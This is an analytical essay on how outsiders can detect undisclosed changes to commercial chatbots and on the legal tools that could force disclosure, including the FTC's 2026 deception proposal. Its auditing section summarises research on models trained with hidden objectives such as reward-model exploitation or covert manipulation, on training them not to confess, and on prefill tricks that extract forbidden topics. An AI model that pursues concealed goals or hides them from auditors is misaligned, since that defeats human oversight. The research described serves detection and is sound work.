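1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
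2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from each source. The sources might be a chatbot last month and the same chatbot today.
3. Count how many positions match when two answers to the same prompt are placed side by side. Average this within the old answers, within the new ones, and between old and new.
4. Add the two averages from within the piles and subtract twice the average between them.
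5. Shuffle the answers between the piles many times and recalculate. If the real result is larger than at least 95 percent of the shuffled ones, conclude that the model changed.

Suppose two old answers match in 12 positions on average, two new answers in 14, and an old and a new answer in 9. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9, or 8. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the result would be close to zero.

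At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the test detected a real change 77.4 percent of the time in the median case. The changes were quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adds a statistical pattern to the text. The test detected the mildest form of quantization much less often.

Fine-tuning matters more for output shaping. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples and detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data. They could detect it even when they had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia articles. A tester may therefore notice that a developer has retrained a model without having to guess what the training was about, though she won't learn the subject from the test.

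Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Using a stricter 1 percent false alarm rate, they found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. At that rate, fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31 services. Only two of the nine companies involved had disclosed a technique that would alter the answers. Most of these differences are more likely due to saving money on computing than to fear of a lawsuit, since a company that only hosts a model gains a lot from running it cheaply.

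More recent tests are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to possible first words of a reply. They ran their test and Gao's on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. Theirs rated an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one with probability 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao's and 0.5 for guessing. Running theirs every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, while Gao's would cost $146.

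Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked some of the providers what had happened, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. The method also needs probabilities, which were supplied by only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models.

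A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes from ordinary text, without access to the model's probabilities. The method looks for prompts at which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which word it produces. The paper reports costs 30 times lower than those of existing methods and accuracy similar to the best tests that use probabilities.

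Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colors. Each model picks some options more often than others, and this pattern can be used to identify it. The researchers asked five questions 50 times each and tested all 240 ways of substituting one model for another among 16 models. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5 percent of their decisions were correct, at a cost of less than five cents per test.

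The test was designed to catch resellers who charge for one model and supply another. It can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute, but the estimate is valid only if every request is equally likely to be switched. OpenAI's safety routing depended on what the user wrote, so a request to pick a color would probably never have triggered it. To detect such routing, a tester would have to take a fingerprint in the middle of an emotional conversation and compare it with one from a similar conversation that she knew the original model had handled.

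None of these tests identifies the cause of a difference. Miao and colleagues note that a new model, an added search tool or other software could produce one, and in their experiments a change of settings alone was sometimes enough. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's test on three unofficial resellers, warns that passing does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers in the sample. If a developer uses a filter to block one mayor's name, a test that asks the chatbot to complete Wikipedia articles or choose colors will miss it.

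### Examining the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can run it as often as they like, look at its internal calculations, and write the beginning of its answer for it. This makes some kinds of training much easier to detect.

#### Unlearning

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to tell whether a model had gone through unlearning. They made versions of ordinary models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, such as information useful for building weapons, using two methods. One disrupts the model's internal representation of the material, and the other penalizes the model for giving its old answers. The researchers then asked the original and altered versions the same questions. The program learned to tell the two apart using either their written answers or their activations, the numbers a model calculates on the way to choosing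 a word.

Detection was more than 90 percent accurate even on questions unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to identify. Chen and colleagues' conference poster shows that the traces were especially clear in the activations. Accuracy from the text alone depends on the model and the method. According to Papernotes' summary of the study, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, the program reading answers to unrelated questions was right 54 percent of the time for a small model altered by the first method, barely better than chance, and 96 percent of the time for a much larger one.

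The program learns from matched pairs from before and after unlearning, but an outsider examining a commercial model rarely has the earlier version. A program trained on one model often works on another. The experiments also removed a broad field of knowledge, and removing a single novel might leave a fainter trace.

A writer would want to know whether the developer had removed her book from its model. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) studied 258 models and identified, with up to 99 percent accuracy, which examples a model had unlearned. Evidence of removal could be valuable in a copyright case, because a developer has no need to remove a book that its model never learned. But Mou reports in a student paper on the same research that accuracy was barely above chance without access to the model's weights. The writer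 would probably need a court order to get that access, unless the developer had published the weights.

#### Forbidden topics

Matched prompts work only if the tester can guess which topics to try. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) get the topics from the model itself. They begin its answer with a line such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let it continue. Each topic it lists starts another round. To confirm that the model avoids a topic, they have it write six requests about the topic and check whether it refuses at least half of them.

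The first test used Tulu 3, a model whose developers had published its safety training data, so the right answers were known. The method found 30 of the 36 forbidden topics according to the detailed results, or 31 according to the abstract. Asking the model to list them found 28 with fewer prompts, so the extra work gained very little on this model.

The method gained much more on a version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found a set of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, protests and human rights, that direct questioning had missed. China's rules on generative AI prohibit content that undermines state power, so a legal motive is plausible. Still, Rager and colleagues point out that their method cannot show whether a developer trained a refusal deliberately or the model learned it accidentally from its data.

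Perplexity, an AI search company, served a censored model by accident. It had retrained DeepSeek's model to remove the political censorship and released the result. The researchers found that the full version discussed all ten of the political topic groups they compared, but a compressed version refused them. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company's own API was using the compressed version. From the outside, Perplexity appeared to have secretly kept the censorship, but the compression had brought it back. Perplexity fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

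The method can work without the weights if an API lets users write the start of the model's answer. Anthropic's API did when the researchers tested it, but those of OpenAI, Google and xAI did not. The method also looks only for refusals, so if a developer trains a model to discuss a lawsuit willingly and always take the company's side, the topic won't appear on the list.

#### Hidden behaviors

Alignment auditing aims to find that kind of slant. Researchers plant a hidden behavior in a model and challenge others to find it. In a 2025 exercise led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

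*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They made four versions of the model for each behavior, combining two ways of teaching the behavior with two ways of teaching the model not to confess it. The agent questioned each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was correct.

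With an ordinary chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The best tool raised the rate to 58 percent by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examined the model's activations did worse overall but helped a great deal in some cases. In one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language.

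The average success rate fell to 22.2 percent on the hardest versions, which had learned the behavior from example conversations and been penalized for admitting it. Developers commonly fine-tune with example conversations, so the low figure may be more relevant to commercial models than the high one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop in other ways. Since every model in the collection had a hidden behavior, the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

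Behaviors that appear only under certain conditions are especially hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding them in a finished model without knowing what to look for. One of its test models adopted a manipulative romantic tone, but only with users who revealed acute emotional distress. A standard set of exam questions would not uncover that behavior. A family suing over a chatbot's treatment of a teenager would want to know about it.

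A model's weights contain only what it learned in training. A researcher who downloads them gets none of the software that the developer runs alongside the model.

| Kind of shaping | Tests of the public product | Tests of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Easy to find if the tester tries the right words | Find nothing |
| System prompt | Can show a gap between app and API, or a change over time | Find nothing |
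| Prompt rewriting | May turn up details the user didn't request, like the words on DALL-E 2's signs | Find nothing |
| Routing | Can show a change of model if the test triggers the switch | Find nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Can show that something changed, but the subject only if the tester tries it | Can find forbidden topics and some hidden behaviors |
| Unlearning | Can find traces in the text of some models | Find stronger traces, and sometimes which text is gone |
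| Choice of training data | Find very little | Find very little, because the model never learned the material |

The most advanced methods of inspection therefore miss filters and system prompts, the tools best suited to suppressing a particular name or song.

### Internal records

A claimant can obtain those records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. Useful documents include old system prompts, lists of blocked terms, instructions to the people who rate answers, and messages about whether to announce a change. The federal rule on later repairs doesn't prevent discovery, because it limits only what a jury hears.

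Large samples of chat logs can reveal restrictions that are rarely triggered. In the copyright suits that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order harmed users' privacy, and the requirement to keep new records ended that September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A restriction that affects 0.03 percent of conversations would appear in about 6,000 of them. An expert might still need the company's internal labels to recognize it, since the text of a chat may not show that software rewrote the prompt or switched the model.

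If a company destroys electronic records it should have kept, and does so to stop an opponent from using them, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable to the company. A developer in a lawsuit therefore can't safely erase an old filter list.

Discovery has limits. A man suing over a false accusation can ask how the developer handled his name, but a judge may not let him see every other name the developer handles that way. Judges often let companies hand over material confidentially, so the claimant's lawyers may learn about a hidden change that users never hear of. Discovery also ends when a case settles, as the families' suits against Character.AI did.

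Motive is the hardest thing to establish. If a company changed its chatbot because it feared a lawsuit, the clearest proof may be an email from its lawyers, but attorney-client privilege generally protects legal advice from discovery. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the company must disclose that it added a filter on a certain date, but it can usually withhold the legal memo recommending one. The claimant must then look for evidence of motive in documents that weren't written to get legal advice, such as an engineer's note that a filtered name came from a complaint, or a product manager's objection to putting the change in the release notes.

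Regulators can investigate without an injured claimant. The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. Its 2025 questions about companion chatbots covered how companies monitored harm and what they told users and parents. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and get access to evaluate it. If Colorado's new law takes effect, the state's attorney general could ask to see developers' logs of changes. Regulators can compare several companies, which a single claimant usually can't, but they may keep much of what they learn confidential.

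Employees may know about a change that outsiders haven't thought to look for, but the law protects them unevenly if they report it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which wouldn't include a secretly blocked name. The state's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected illegal conduct, but covert output shaping is often legal, or at least not clearly illegal. An employee who told a reporter about it simply because she thought the public ought to know could lose her job.

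### Why tests seldom establish the motive

In most of the known cases, outsiders worked out what had changed but not why. Users found ChatGPT's name filter within days, yet OpenAI has never explained why the list included Jonathan Zittrain. Stray words on signs in DALL-E 2's images revealed the method but not the reason. Chauvin and colleagues dated suspected changes to within about a day but got no explanation from the companies. In Perplexity's case, the obvious guess about the motive would have been wrong.

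Volkswagen's diesel scandal followed the same order. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove its cars on ordinary roads and measured pollution many times higher than in official tests. Volkswagen attributed the difference to technical problems for more than a year. It admitted using software to cheat on the tests in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its next models. The criminal investigation later produced a detailed account of the motive, which was that engineers couldn't meet American limits within their budget and schedule.

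The wording of an instruction sometimes reveals its purpose, as with the leaked line that told Claude never to admit to copyright infringement. But the wording doesn't reveal why the company left the instruction unpublished.

Public tests can provide some evidence about a developer's motive if they compare the right cases. Suppose a tester finds 40 people about whom a chatbot has made false accusations, all with similar press coverage, and 20 of them threatened to sue. If the chatbot now refuses to discuss 12 of those 20 but only one of the others, legal threats are a very likely reason for most of the refusals. Testers can also compare locations. If ChatGPT refused to quote the nine songs in the *GEMA* case to users in Germany but quoted them elsewhere, the Munich ruling would be the obvious explanation. No one appears to have published a study of either kind, though both would cost little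 to run.

Such a study would show why a company changed its answers but not why it kept quiet about the change, because the decision not to publish a notice doesn't affect what the model writes. The tester can check old help pages and release notes to confirm that no notice appeared. She would need the company's records or a witness to learn whether someone rejected a notice for fear of lawsuits or nobody thought of writing one.

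## Treating undisclosed steering as consumer deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a company that misleads its customers violates it whatever the motive. A regulator enforcing it therefore doesn't have to prove why a developer kept quiet about a change, which outsiders can seldom do. In July 2026, the FTC proposed using this law against developers that steer their models' answers without telling users. It blamed some of that steering on state liability laws.

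### What the FTC has to prove

Under a test the FTC announced in 1983, a company deceives consumers if its claims, omissions or practices are likely to mislead people acting reasonably. The deception must also be material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the agency doesn't have to show that the company fooled a particular customer.

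Express claims are the easiest to check because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compare what a company said its product would do with what the product did. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), who directed the agency's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, points to the FTC's recent cases against DoNotPay, which advertised a robot lawyer, and Evolv, which sold weapons scanners.

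Implied claims are harder to prove than express ones. The FTC can rely on its own reading if an advertisement's implication is reasonably clear. Otherwise it needs evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement, such as a copy test. In a copy test, researchers show the real advertisement to one group and an altered version to another, then ask both groups what the company promised. Suppose 45 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second think a chatbot's maker promised politically neutral answers. The part the researchers altered then accounts for about 30 of the 45 percentage points.

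The FTC ignores "puffery", meaning boasts too vague or exaggerated for reasonable people to take literally. It presumes that express claims are material but has promised to take special care with some implied claims.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It usually gets an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires the company to stop, and it can seek penalties if the company violates it. For a developer that hides a change, the immediate consequences of an FTC case are therefore mostly legal fees, bad publicity and years of supervision.

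### The proposed policy statement, step by step

The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal, according to the announcement by the FTC (2026). The FTC published the nine-page text in the Federal Register on July 7, as 91 Fed. Reg. 41638. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* traces the agency's reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

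1. AI companies have promised users the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC infers this from their marketing and from the basic purpose of a tool sold to solve problems.
2. Users rely on the promise. One developer found that people accept answers without checking the facts more than 90 percent of the time.
3. A developer that deliberately steers answers toward an objective users didn't request and wouldn't expect is likely to deceive them. It doesn't matter whether the developer wanted to obey a state law, calm public criticism or promote its own politics.
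4. The developer can avoid liability by disclosing the objective clearly enough to change what users expect.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how many women sat in the US Senate in 1900. The correct answer is none, but the developer has secretly trained the model to give a higher number because it wants history to look fairer. The FTC's deception theory fits this case well, since the student receives propaganda in response to a factual question. If the model gave a wrong number by accident, the FTC would treat the answer as a hallucination, which doesn't violate Section 5 by itself. A company could still violate Section 5 by deceiving users about how often its model makes such errors.

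Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) reports that a disclosure may not be enough if it is "buried in terms of service" or made in a single notice that later marketing obscures. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that the notice must be more prominent and persistent the more a developer's objective conflicts with what users expect.

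A developer would have to tell users that it makes a certain kind of change to answers, and probably something about the rule it follows. The FTC doesn't clearly require a notice on each affected answer. The law firm Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could simply state that its outputs comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. That statement would disclose a reason for changing answers but almost nothing about which answers change or how.

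Anthropic's original plan to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers without a notice would have been a fairly good test case, since few customers would have found it in the long system card. The plan did not involve political ideology, which suggests that the FTC's basic idea is more useful than the examples it chose.

The FTC stopped taking comments on its proposed policy statement on July 31 and began processing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026). Even a final version would have limited force because, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains, a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to bring a case and persuade a court that a particular company had deceived its users.

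### Which legal motives the proposal exempts

The FTC says motive is irrelevant, but it doesn't treat all legal motives alike. Its main example of deceptive steering is a developer that changes outputs to avoid disparate impact claims. According to Sayyed, a footnote exempts refusals to produce unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity, and the agency doesn't explain why these wouldn't mislead users.

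"Unprotected" here presumably means outside the First Amendment's protection for speech. On that reading, the four bodies of law come out differently:

| Legal risk behind the change | Treatment under the proposal | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Deceptive unless adequately disclosed | What the notice must say |
| Defamation | Exempt if the model refuses to repeat a defamatory statement | Accurate statements that the same filter blocks |
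| Copyright | Probably exempt if the model refuses to produce an infringing copy | Lawful quotations that the same filter blocks |
| Personal injury | Exempt for cybersecurity limits, otherwise unclear | Whether users expect the safeguard |

For defamation, the exemption fits a filter on the specific accusation much better than a filter on a person's name. In the earlier example of a falsely accused man, about 70 percent of the answers blocked by the accusation filter contained the falsehood, compared with only 5 percent of those blocked by the name filter. Defamation law gives the developer a reason to prefer the cruder name filter, but the FTC's exemption would favor the more accurate accusation filter if the agency applied it strictly.

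The First Amendment generally protects a false statement about a public figure unless the speaker acted with actual malice, so a chatbot's false story about a mayor may be protected speech before anyone complains about it. After the mayor sends a detailed complaint, the developer has a much better argument that repeating the story would be unprotected defamation, so the exemption would cover the kind of block that Volokh wants the law to require.

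The same difficulty arises with copyright. The First Amendment does not give anyone a general right to distribute someone else's novel, so a refusal to recite one is probably exempt. But copyright law permits fair use, and a filter that stops a critic from quoting two lines of a song may block protected speech. The exemption also covers refusals but not substituted text. If a user asks for a poem's exact text and the chatbot presents a deliberate paraphrase as the original, the developer has misled the user, which a plain refusal would not do.

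To treat a block outside the exemption as deceptive, the FTC would still have to show that users expected something else and cared about the difference. A restriction on one person's name would matter to very few subscribers, and an error message at least shows them they have no answer. A biography that silently omits a politician's conviction would be easier to challenge because readers would think it was complete.

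The FTC has an even simpler argument about unlabeled routing. When a subscriber selects GPT-4o and another model answers, the model's name is an express claim about what the subscriber is using, so the agency wouldn't need to infer a promise from a slogan. OpenAI could reply that it announced the routing in advance, and the dispute would then be about whether the announcement was prominent enough.

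### What users expect

The FTC's use of "accuracy" is open to the objection that no model has a neutral starting point. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a medical system that classifies scans, because doctors can check the results. They compare a chatbot to a search engine, which can return wrong results but whose method of ranking pages cannot sensibly be called accurate or inaccurate. ACT, a trade group for app developers, says that the best output for a creative writing tool differs from the best output for a children's assistant.

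The FTC has a partial answer, since it wouldn't need an unshaped model for comparison. Moriarty (2026) explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the legal analysis concerns what companies say about their models, not what the models output. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised a former FTC chair, thinks a company could make its chatbot as "woke" as it liked, provided it didn't promise otherwise.

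That answer works only if the promise is specific. Sayyed would therefore limit the theory to things the FTC can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. His version would cover the secret training in the Senate example but not advice about a marriage, where several answers could be equally good. This limit seems right, since a developer can't know whether it has departed from "the best output" when nobody can say what that is.

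The FTC also has little evidence of what users expect. Its figure of over 90 percent shows that people rely on chatbots, not that they believe developers trained the models for accuracy alone. These users might expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, politeness and the law. The FTC concedes that AI systems often pursue several objectives, and that this will often match users' expectations. Sayyed thinks the agency must explain which undisclosed objectives users don't expect.

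Much of the marketing is also too vague to settle the matter. Sayyed considers slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" puffery. The International Center for Law & Economics examined the claims of major AI providers and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complains that the agency doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. According to Sayyed, the FTC's main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks.

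The agency's best reply is that it can collect the missing evidence by running copy tests, surveying users and ordering companies to explain their training. In some omission cases, it can also presume what consumers believe without a survey. The subject is plausibly important to consumers. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a think tank's comment, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people use AI for financial, legal and medical questions.

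But a presumption about omissions has limits. Moriarty cites a case against International Harvester over tractors that could spray hot fuel. FTC staff argued that selling a tractor implied that it was reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners rejected this theory because it would have expanded deception "virtually without limits", and treated the company's conduct as unfair instead. An unfairness claim requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. The FTC takes no position on unfairness in the AI proposal, so it has to rely on the implied promise.

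Sayyed also thinks the FTC should consider whether the market can discipline developers. The agency has said it will hesitate to bring cases over cheap, frequently purchased products that customers can easily judge, and chatbots are cheap and easy to compare. This argument is good for chatbots that give obviously bad answers but weak for hidden steering. A subscriber who asks five questions has almost no chance of noticing a rise in refusals that a careful tester would need hundreds of prompts to detect.

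### One-sided examples and free speech

The FTC's examples of steering all concern one side of American politics, including "equity", correcting "historical injustices" and avoiding disparate impact. Sayyed argues that an undisclosed safety refusal frustrates a user's request in the same formal sense as an undisclosed equity rule. He says the agency should treat both alike unless it has evidence that users expect one and not the other.

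A defender of the proposal could reply that examples don't limit a legal test. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that secretly favored its owner's political party or, as Moriarty suggests, one that recommended products to benefit advertisers. The exemption for cybersecurity might also be justified, because most people would probably expect a chatbot to refuse to write malware. Both replies are reasonable, but the FTC could have avoided the problem by including examples from the other side and giving evidence for the exemptions.

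Moriarty also questions the FTC's consistency. Andrew Ferguson, its chairman, dissented when the agency referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. He said the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. Several states sued over the same chatbot, alleging that Snap had called it safe for children although it gave advice on hiding drugs from parents. The FTC's complaint isn't public, so Ferguson may have had a good reason to treat it differently. But from what is public, a broken promise about child safety looks like a simpler deception case than an implied promise about ideology.

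One-sided examples also strengthen the free speech objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as expression. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that training a model involves similar choices. They imagine the FTC telling newspapers that they have promised readers the truth and ordering any paper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer, which few people would call consumer protection.

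Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, doesn't think the agency has explained how its authority over such statements covers the behavior of AI models. If a company advertises that its chatbot has no political instructions and then secretly adds one, the FTC can punish the false advertisement without judging any of the chatbot's answers. If the company has promised only that the chatbot is helpful, the agency must decide which answers count as distorted, which makes the newspaper comparison much stronger.

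Courts allow the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial settings. The government could probably make a company reveal that it instructs its model to avoid group stereotypes. But Sayyed sees a constitutional problem if the FTC requires the company to say that it puts "ideology" ahead of users' objectives, because the company would be adopting the government's criticism of its own product.

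### Executive Order 14365 and the preemption dispute

The FTC wrote the proposal because President Trump told it to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a bill's ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump pursued similar aims through Executive Order 14365. He created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and called for federal legislation to override conflicting state laws. He also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its authority over deceptive practices overrides state laws requiring changes to models' "truthful outputs".

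The FTC missed that deadline by almost four months. By then Colorado, the order's main target, had replaced its AI law. The agency applied the theory to the new law anyway, objecting that developers might still be liable for discrimination by their customers and might alter their models to avoid liability.

Federal law can override a state law without expressly saying so if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. The FTC relies mainly on the second ground, which Ferguson called "an incoherent doctrine" when he worked for Virginia, according to Moriarty. The agency's best argument, outlined by Arnold & Porter, is that state liability may pressure developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to describe fully to users. That would make hidden distortion more likely even if no state law required anyone to hide it.

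Sayyed answers that a company can obey the state law and tell users that it does. Section 5 prohibits a mismatch between a company's statements about its model and the model's design, so an accurate notice removes the deception. Steptoe finds the same solution in the FTC's own discussion of disclosure.

The developer of the résumé-screening model that marked applicants down for career gaps could write, "We retrained this model to ignore career gaps, partly to reduce an unjustified difference between men and women." An employer reading this would know what the model does and why, so the developer could comply with Colorado law without deceiving the employer.

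Sayyed's answer shows that the two laws don't necessarily conflict, but disclosure may still be expensive, because a rejected man could use the same sentence in a disparate treatment claim. The developer might therefore prefer silence even though both consumer protection law and Colorado's disclosure rules favor the notice. Sayyed argues that the burden of disclosing isn't enough for preemption. That seems right here, since much of the burden comes from the risk of a disparate treatment claim, which exists under federal law with or without Colorado's rules.

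A nonbinding statement is also a poor way to override a state law, because courts decide whether laws conflict and give an agency's informal opinion limited weight. To create binding duties for the whole industry, the FTC would have to follow a slower rulemaking process with hearings and a record of evidence. The agency claimed less about preemption in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, which Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* dates to August 2026. In it, the FTC said it would stop bringing disparate impact claims, but noted in the first footnote that the statement does not preempt state law.

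### Disclosure terms for federal purchases

The government has more freedom to set conditions when it is the customer. In Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, Trump barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order names several ideas the administration dislikes, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

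Under Trump's executive order, a developer may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a language model it sells to a federal agency unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, test results or similar documents. Trump told the White House budget office to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. Contracts must also allow the government to charge a vendor for the cost of removing a model that breaks the rules.

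In guidance issued in December 2025, the budget office told agencies to request at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, a user guide and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies that want more detail can ask about training, system prompts, bias tests and changes made by other companies that supply the product.

These terms reward openness more directly than the FTC's proposal does, because a developer that discloses a judgment may keep both the judgment and the contract. But the documents go to the agency, so a developer could explain its system prompt to a federal purchasing officer and still keep it secret from ordinary subscribers.

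Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the government may generally choose which speech it buys, but they object to using Section 5 to impose similar preferences on products sold to everyone else.

### Whether the threat could cause quiet political changes

A developer can respond to the FTC's proposal by disclosing a disputed objective or dropping it. Suppose an undisclosed instruction tells a chatbot to mention racial disparities when it discusses mortgage lending. In this example, with invented figures, disclosing the instruction would cost the developer $4 million, mostly in lost government business, and dropping it would cost $1 million in lost subscribers. Hiding it carries a 20 percent chance of discovery and a $3 million penalty, for an expected cost of $0.6 million, so the developer keeps it hidden.

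Now suppose the threat of an FTC case raises the penalty to $10 million. Hiding the instruction has an expected cost of $2 million, so the developer drops it. Disclosure is still the most expensive choice. The threat of a penalty for concealment leads a developer to disclose a change only if disclosing it costs less than dropping it, and political pressure raises the cost of disclosure.

The developer would also have reason to drop the instruction quietly. If it announced the change, supporters of the old answers would criticize it for giving in, and opponents would learn that it had been steering the model. Removing an instruction shapes outputs as much as adding one does, so if users didn't know about the removal, the government would have caused the kind of covert political change it was trying to prevent.

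That change could be deceptive by the FTC's own logic, because the agency lists public pressure over politically sensitive answers among the possible motives for steering. But the current commissioners seem unlikely to punish a company for moving in the direction they want, and Moriarty points out that none of them is from the opposing party. A future commission could apply the same theory to answers about vaccines or climate change, which gives developers some reason to avoid catering too eagerly to either party's preferences.

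Officials can exert this kind of pressure without bringing a case. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call it "jawboning", meaning informal pressure on a company to restrict speech. They think the proposal's vague terms and political origin make jawboning easier. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a similar warning from February 2026, when the FTC told Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users.

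There is no documented case of a developer quietly changing a model because of the FTC's proposal. Testers could look for one by comparing answers from before and after July 1, 2026, as AI Watchman already does for refusals on hundreds of social issues. A sudden change confined to the ideas listed in Executive Order 14319 would be suspicious, particularly if it appeared in models sold to the government but not in similar models from companies with no federal business. Even then, the developer might have changed its answers to win contracts rather than to avoid an FTC case, and probably only its internal records would show which.

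## Settlements and rulings on whether changes must be visible

A settlement or court order can require a company to disclose a change it would otherwise have kept quiet. Few chatbot cases have reached that stage, but courts and regulators have longer experience with companies that deliver ads, score tenants and list search results. Those companies' systems select or score things instead of writing sentences, so the lessons apply only partly to chatbots.

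### The housing-ad settlement with Meta

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Meta decides which members of it see the ad. If a landlord asks to reach every adult in a city, Meta's software might show the ad mostly to white women because it predicts that they are most likely to click. The Justice Department sued Meta over its housing ads in June 2022, alleging that the company's targeting tools and delivery algorithms relied partly on traits such as race and sex. The department claimed both disparate treatment and disparate impact, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023).

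Meta settled the same day and denied wrongdoing. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also gave up a tool for finding people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and promised to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The system works as follows:

1. The advertiser declares that an ad concerns housing. Meta also looks for undeclared housing ads.
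2. Meta sets a baseline from the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad in the past 30 days. It counts what share of all the ads they saw went to each sex and racial group. Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.
3. Once enough people have seen the housing ad, the system compares its audience with the baseline.
4. If a group has seen too little of the ad, the system raises the bids for showing it to people likely to correct the imbalance, or lowers the bids for others.

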